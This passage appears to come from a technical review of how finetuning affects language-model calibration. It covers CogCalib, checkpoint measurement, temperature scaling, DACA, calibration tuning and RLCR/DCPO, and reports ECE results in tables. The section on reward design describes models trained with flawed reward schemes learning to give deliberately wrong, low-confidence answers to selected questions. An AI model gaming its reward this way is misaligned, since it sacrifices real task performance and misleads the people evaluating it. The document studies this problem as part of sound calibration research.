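L = cross-entropy + α × penalty, if cross-entropy ≤ t

L = cross-entropy, otherwise

α sets the strength of the penalty, which can be label smoothing, a version of it that penalises only logit gaps above a set margin, or a term that rewards flatter probabilities. The threshold correctly sorted about 99% of multiple-choice examples and about 84% of open-ended questions into known and unknown.

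The sorting changes during training. Once the model has learned a new fact, its loss on that example falls below the threshold, and CogCalib begins to apply the penalty to discourage further increases in confidence.

On Llama 3 8B, CogCalib reduced ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary finetuning. The table shows results for the version with label smoothing, trained using LoRA and tested on the tasks the model had trained on.

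| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CogCalib | ECE, ordinary | ECE, CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% | 85.6% | 0.112 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4% | 81.6% | 0.165 | 0.048 |
| WinoGrande, small | 78.0% | 80.1% | 0.205 | 0.089 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 84.5% | 84.5% | 0.148 | 0.041 |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 90.2% | 0.095 | 0.020 |

The benefit carried over to unfamiliar subjects but was smaller. After training on OpenBookQA, the model's ECE on MMLU's psychology questions fell from 0.234 to 0.148, but the model was still very overconfident.

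Sorting the examples takes more work than smoothing all of them, and is probably most worthwhile when the purpose of finetuning is to teach new material. Wang and colleagues compared CogCalib with a uniform penalty and with a penalty on randomly chosen examples. Both alternatives lowered accuracy, apparently because penalizing new facts makes them harder to learn. Huang and colleagues saw almost no such loss with uniform smoothing, but they used broad instruction data, which may require the model to learn few new facts.

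CogCalib's results also depend on the strength of the penalty. With the term that rewards flatter probabilities, ECE on ARC-Challenge was 0.072 at a strength of 0.1, but between 0.154 and 0.159 at the three other strengths Wang and colleagues tried. With the margin version of smoothing, ECE fell steadily as the strength rose, from 0.126 to 0.024 when the margin was zero. The results for Mistral on unfamiliar subjects are unusable because the published table repeats the figures for Llama 2 13B.

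A larger limitation is that all the starting models had already been instruction-finetuned. CogCalib might not protect a base model during its first instruction finetuning, and some of the improvement may come from repairing damage done by that earlier finetuning.

### What to measure at each checkpoint

None of these settings is reliable enough to replace measurement. *Confident in a Confidence Score* tracked models over ten epochs and found that the prediction–rejection ratio could fall by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. The best confidence measure also changed during training. For Qwen2.5 14B on translation, one measure ranked the outputs best in the early epochs and another did later.

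A developer should save checkpoints several times per epoch and compare each with the model before finetuning, using the same questions. A single test at the end would not show when accuracy stopped rising while confidence continued to rise.

At least three sets of questions are useful:

- Held-out questions from the finetuning task show whether the model is still learning.
- Questions on subjects the finetuning data don't cover show whether confidence has spread further than accuracy. If users will write in other languages, this set should include those too.
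- Questions that resemble real use, in the chat template and answer style of the finished product, show what users will get.

The basic figures for each set are accuracy, average confidence, ECE and AUROC. Average confidence minus accuracy is the easiest to interpret, since it shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident and doesn't depend on bins. For free-text answers, the developer should measure confidence by repeated sampling, at least on a subset.

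The sets must also be large enough to show the changes that matter. With 100 questions and 70% accuracy, chance alone moves measured accuracy by about 4.6 points in either direction, which would hide most of those changes. With 1,000 questions, the figure is 1.4 points.

A reasonable rule is to keep the earliest checkpoint at which accuracy on the task has stopped improving, unless a later one is better calibrated on the unfamiliar questions. The developer should then report the chosen checkpoint's calibration on a separate set of questions, because the questions used to choose the best of many checkpoints will make it look better than it is.

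## Can calibration be restored after finetuning?

Developers can largely restore a model's calibration after finetuning, as long as the questions it answers resemble the ones used to recalibrate it. Dividing an instruct model's logits by a well-chosen temperature often cuts its ECE roughly in half without changing its answers, and developers can choose that temperature using the base model instead of labelled answers. Further training can reduce the error more, or teach a model to state better-calibrated confidence, but this training needs labelled data and its benefits usually shrink on unfamiliar subjects.

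### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T. To choose it, a developer collects N questions with known answers that the model hasn't trained on, and finds the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss:

L(T) = −(1 / N) × Σ log p(y; T)

Here p(y; T) is the probability of the right answer y after the division. If s stands for 1 / T, the slope of the loss on one question is

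dL/ds = Σ p(j) × z(j) − z(y)

The sum is the average logit under the model's own probabilities, and z(y) is the logit of the right answer. In an overconfident model, the sum is larger than z(y) on average, so the fit lowers s, which raises T, until the two averages match.

Temperature scaling can bring a model's average confidence into line with its accuracy. But it barely changes how the model ranks its answers by confidence, so it can't restore resolution that the model lost in finetuning.

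A single temperature also can't calibrate a model on tasks where it is equally confident but not equally accurate. Suppose a model answers two-option questions on two tasks, always with a gap of 3 between the logits, and is right 73% of the time on the first task and 88% on the second.

| Temperature | Confidence on both tasks | Error on first task | Error on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | +22 points | +7 points |
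| 1.5 | 88% | +15 points | 0 |
| 2 | 82% | +9 points | −6 points |
| 3 | 73% | 0 | −15 points |

Kadavath and colleagues used a constant temperature of 2.5. He and colleagues found that the same temperature worked fairly well for Llama-2-Chat, but they point out that the best temperature can differ greatly between tasks.

A temperature fitted on one dataset can worsen calibration on another. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration-Tuning*, finetuned Llama 2 7B on instructions, after which its ECE on MMLU was 0.227. Fitting a temperature on MMLU's own training questions lowered the ECE to 0.125, but fitting one on other question-answering datasets raised it from 0.227 to 0.310.

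### Using the base model as the reference

Labelling questions for every task is expensive, so He et al. tried to fit a temperature for each task from only five labelled questions. Ordinary temperature scaling is unreliable with so few. A model with 70% accuracy gets all five right about 17% of the time, and the loss is then lowest as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes the model's confidence to 100% on every question. On OpenBookQA, temperatures fitted this way worsened Llama-2-Chat's calibration.

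Their solution was to fit the temperature to the base model's probabilities instead of the answer key. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(T) = Σ p(j; base) × log( p(j; base) / p(j; T) )

The sum runs over the answer options, and the method averages D over the questions. A label only identifies the right answer, such as B, whereas the base model might give B 70%, C 20% and the others 5% each. The base model's probabilities therefore provide much more information per question about how confident the instruct model should be.

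The five labels are still useful because a base model is best calibrated when its prompt contains solved examples. He et al. put the five questions in all 120 possible orders. For each order, they showed the base model the first four questions with their answers and compared the two models only on the last question. This was the only method they tested that improved Llama-2-Chat's calibration on every task. It depends on the base model being available and calibrated for the task.

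### Why disagreements must be left out

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that needs no labels. Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA) minimises the same divergence on unlabelled questions, but only those where the base and instruct models choose the same answer.

When the two models choose different answers, the base model's confidence doesn't apply to the instruct model's answer. If the base model chooses B with 70% confidence and the instruct model chooses A, the 70% indicates how often B is right. The instruct model is usually more accurate, so matching its confidence to the base model's would leave it underconfident. If the models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those questions the base model is right 30% of the time and the instruct model 55%, a perfect match would make the instruct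 model's average confidence across all questions 5 points too low.

Disagreements between the base and instruct models also push the temperature up. Suppose a question has two options, and the instruct model prefers A while the base model gives A only 30%. Raising the temperature lowers the instruct model's confidence in A towards 50% but never below it, because temperature can't change the order of the options. The best fit to that question is therefore an infinite temperature.

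Luo and colleagues state as a general result that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the instruct model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. This is true for two options but not for four. For example, if the instruct model's logits are 3, 2, 0 and 0 and the base model's probabilities are 20%, 70%, 5% and 5%, the best temperature is about 2.2. The best temperature is infinite only if the average of the instruct model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is no higher than their unweighted average. The practical advice still holds, since disagreements tend to push the temperature too high. In an experiment with Yi-1.5 9B, the temperature rose steadily when the researchers fitted it on disagreements alone.

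Selecting questions by agreement introduces two errors of its own. When the two models agree, their accuracy tends to be higher than the base model's confidence, and the instruct model is less reliable on the questions left out. These errors work in opposite directions, so they may partly cancel.

DACA did about as well as temperature scaling that uses labels. The table shows ECE averaged over MMLU's 57 subjects, with a separate temperature for each subject.

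| Instruct model | No repair | DACA, no labels | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The labelled version was at a disadvantage because it had few validation questions per subject. Part of the remaining error is also probably due to chance, because many subjects have only about a hundred test questions.

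The reference model doesn't have to be the instruct model's own base version. Luo and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080 using three small open base models. Outsiders can therefore recalibrate a closed model if its developer provides answer probabilities. For open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues applied DACA to P(True), which lowered Qwen2.5 32B's ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.310 to 0.052.

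They also applied DACA to Llama 3.1 8B after each stage of post-training. Before DACA, ECE on the medical questions was 0.149 after supervised finetuning, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Most of the increase after supervised finetuning came from DPO. DACA brought all three versions down to between 0.046 and 0.060, so the extra overconfidence was no harder to remove.

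*DiCal* (2026), a follow-up, also tries to correct for changes in how the model arrives at its answers. It reports an ECE of 0.029 on MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.078 for DACA and 0.108 without repair.

### More finetuning, on exam questions

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence to preference collapse and improved the calibration of four models with further supervised training. Their method, calibration-aware finetuning, trained LoRA adapters on 3,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and a medical exam dataset, with a very low learning rate and a loss computed only on the answer. Across the four models, ECE on new questions from the same mixture fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065.

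The table compares this with temperature scaling, on the mixture and on the unfamiliar ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Mixture, temperature | Mixture, finetuning | ARC-Challenge, temperature | ARC-Challenge, finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

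Finetuning did better than temperature scaling on the mixture for all four models, but on ARC-Challenge for only two. When the error was averaged over all the option letters, temperature scaling did better on the mixture for every model. Label smoothing works well during instruction finetuning, but it improved calibration little when applied afterward, leaving ECEs of 0.101 to 0.190.

Training on single right answers can damage calibration, but it repaired the damage in these models because they got more than a third of the exam questions wrong, often with high confidence. Each confident error carries a large penalty, so until the model memorises the answers, the easiest way to lower the loss is to become less confident where it is unreliable. Xiao and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to knowledge of the subject, but accuracy on the mixture rose by only 1 to 4 points, so new knowledge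 probably explains little of it.

### Is there an accuracy above which calibration is impossible?

Xiao and colleagues also claim that a model can be perfectly calibrated only up to a certain accuracy. They define a target model as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero, and call more accurate models "non-calibratable". In their illustration, the threshold is 60% accuracy.

A simple construction shows that this can't be true in general. If a model gets 80% of four-option questions right, we can keep its answers but give each top answer a confidence of 80% and split the other 20% evenly among the remaining options. Every answer's confidence then equals the model's accuracy, so the ECE is zero. This works at any accuracy above 25%. Even the most accurate model can therefore have an ECE of zero, so no model is above the threshold.

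The claim still fails under a stricter definition of calibration, which requires the probabilities of all four options to be calibrated at once. A model could meet this definition by reporting, whenever it picks A, how often A, B, C and D are each right on the questions where it picks A, and doing the same for the other letters. If B were right more often than A on the questions where the model picks A, it could become more accurate by switching to B.

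The paper proves a lower bound on the average distance between a model's probabilities and the target model's, and this bound grows with the difference in accuracy. But a model can be far from the target on individual questions and still be calibrated overall, as the 80% model shows, and the paper proves only an upper bound for ECE. The theorems on distance also assume that a model can represent any probabilities. Under that assumption, the target model would give 100% to every right answer, and the threshold would be 100%.

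The claim could hold if the set of possible models excluded ones like the 80% model, perhaps because a given architecture and training method can't produce them. The limit would then follow from the definition, and correcting the model's outputs could still overcome it. The claim could also hold if it required confidence to match the target model's probabilities on each question, which is a stricter condition than calibration. The lower bound would then apply directly.

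Training can still trade calibration for accuracy. When Xiao and colleagues also trained on the text of the questions and added a penalty for miscalibration, accuracy on the mixture rose by 17 to 23 points, but ECE was higher than with the simpler method for all four models. That gain is surprisingly large for 3,000 examples. Overlap between the training and test questions may explain part of it, since accuracy rose by only 2 to 8 points on ARC-Challenge.

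### Training a model to judge its own answers

Another approach leaves the answer probabilities alone and trains the model to judge separately whether its answers are correct. In calibration tuning, Kapoor and colleagues had a finetuned Llama 2 7B answer questions, then asked it whether each answer was correct. They used LoRA to train these judgements with cross-entropy against the correct labels, and added a penalty for changing how the model answers questions.

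On MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, the ECE of these judgements fell from 0.153 to 0.121, and the share of correct verdicts rose from 53% to 64%. The improvement in ECE is modest, and a temperature fitted on MMLU did almost as well, with 0.125, but calibration tuning needed no MMLU labels. For Llama-2-Chat 13B, training on multiple-choice questions also improved calibration on open-ended ones in all but one of MMLU's 57 subjects. In some subjects, though, the model's confidence only became lower overall and still didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

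Calibration tuning worked slightly better when it used different datasets from the instruction finetuning (ECE 0.121) than when it used the same ones (0.132). A model's accuracy on questions it has already trained on probably overstates its accuracy on new ones. The method also worked best with two copies of the model, one to write the answers and a tuned one to judge them. When the tuned copy did both, accuracy fell from 49.3% to 47.0% and ECE rose to 0.136.

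Learned confidence judgements can generalise to new topics. Yax and colleagues (2026) added LoRA adapters and a small output to ten models, and trained them to predict, before answering, the probability of choosing the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics always differed from the training topics. The confidence that the models stated before training had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy, while the added output's predictions after training had a correlation of 0.73. Because the two figures measure confidence in different ways, the comparison slightly overstates the effect of training.

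What the models had learned depended on how close the test questions were to the training data. Yax and colleagues measured consistency as 1 minus the normalised entropy of the answer options, so it is 1 when one option has all the probability. Qwen3.5 9B gave these correlations:

| Training and test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, closely related topics | 0.99 | 0.84 |
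| Medicine, separate topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on medical questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, which is what random guessing would achieve, although its actual accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

The repair may still help a finetuned model on average. A model could learn that answers it gives 95% of the time are usually right only 80% of the time, and lower its confidence to match in other subjects. A correlation wouldn't detect that improvement. But the model's confidence still wouldn't show which of its consistent answers in an unfamiliar subject were wrong. The results cover small models that answered without chain-of-thought.

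### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model only for right answers, so its stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons, answers and states a confidence q, and it receives

reward = o − (q − o)²

where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

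p − p × (1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting calibrated confidence. The maximum is p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Other combinations can reward deliberate mistakes. The table shows the expected reward for a calibrated model under three schemes.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness plus Brier score | Correctness plus log loss |
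|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a model is rewarded only by the Brier score, an obviously wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns more than an honest attempt with a 70% chance of being right. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes this kind of reward as a baseline and attributes it to Damani and colleagues, but they also reward correctness. Log loss is also a proper loss, but its penalties have no upper limit and can outweigh the reward for correctness.

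In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out in general which reward schemes avoid the problem. The Brier score can be weighted at most as heavily as correctness. If its weight is doubled, a calibrated attempt with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.12 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. Their experiments confirmed that models trained with flawed schemes can learn to give wrong, low-confidence answers to selected questions.

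Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed relevant paragraphs from many questions to make some of them hard to answer. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets.

| Version | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other data | ECE, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
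| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and halved the base model's error on unfamiliar ones. The remaining ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high, and the model's confidences in contradictory answers to them often added up to more than 100%. The gain came mainly from the reward, since asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. All these figures are for verbalised confidence. The base model was already very poor at expressing this, so RLCR mostly taught a new skill rather than restoring lost calibration.

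Researchers disagree about whether the extra reward reduces accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that RLCR reduced accuracy on competition mathematics, which they attribute to a conflict during training. If a model's more confident solutions are also more often right, making them rarer lowers both its average confidence and its accuracy. This doesn't contradict the formula for RLCR, which describes the best possible result but not how training gets there.

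Their method, DCPO, avoids the conflict by rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, with each reward applied only to its own tokens. The confidence reward also uses the share of correct answers among several attempts at the question, which is less noisy than a single result. On five mathematics tests, DCPO lowered Qwen3 8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combined reward but has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

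### What each repair needs

| Repair | Labelled answers | Base model | Access to the finetuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary temperature scaling | Yes, from the same task | No | Answer probabilities |
| He and colleagues' temperature | Five per task | Yes | Answer probabilities |
| DACA | None | Yes, but another family's will do | Answer probabilities |
| Calibration-aware finetuning | 3,000 in the experiment | No | Weights |
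| Calibration tuning | Yes, but existing finetuning data can supply them | No | Weights |
| RLCR and DCPO | Yes, or an automatic check | No | Weights |

For multiple-choice questions, DACA is the sensible first choice when a suitable base model is available, because it can use unlabelled questions from real users, which are easy to collect and match the task. Adjusting the temperature is less useful for free text, where the probability of one wording isn't the model's confidence in its meaning. Developers who can train the model can instead teach it to judge or state its confidence, preferably on the subjects its users will ask about. Someone who sees only the model's text can start a new conversation, present the answer as their own, and ask how confident the model is that it's correct.
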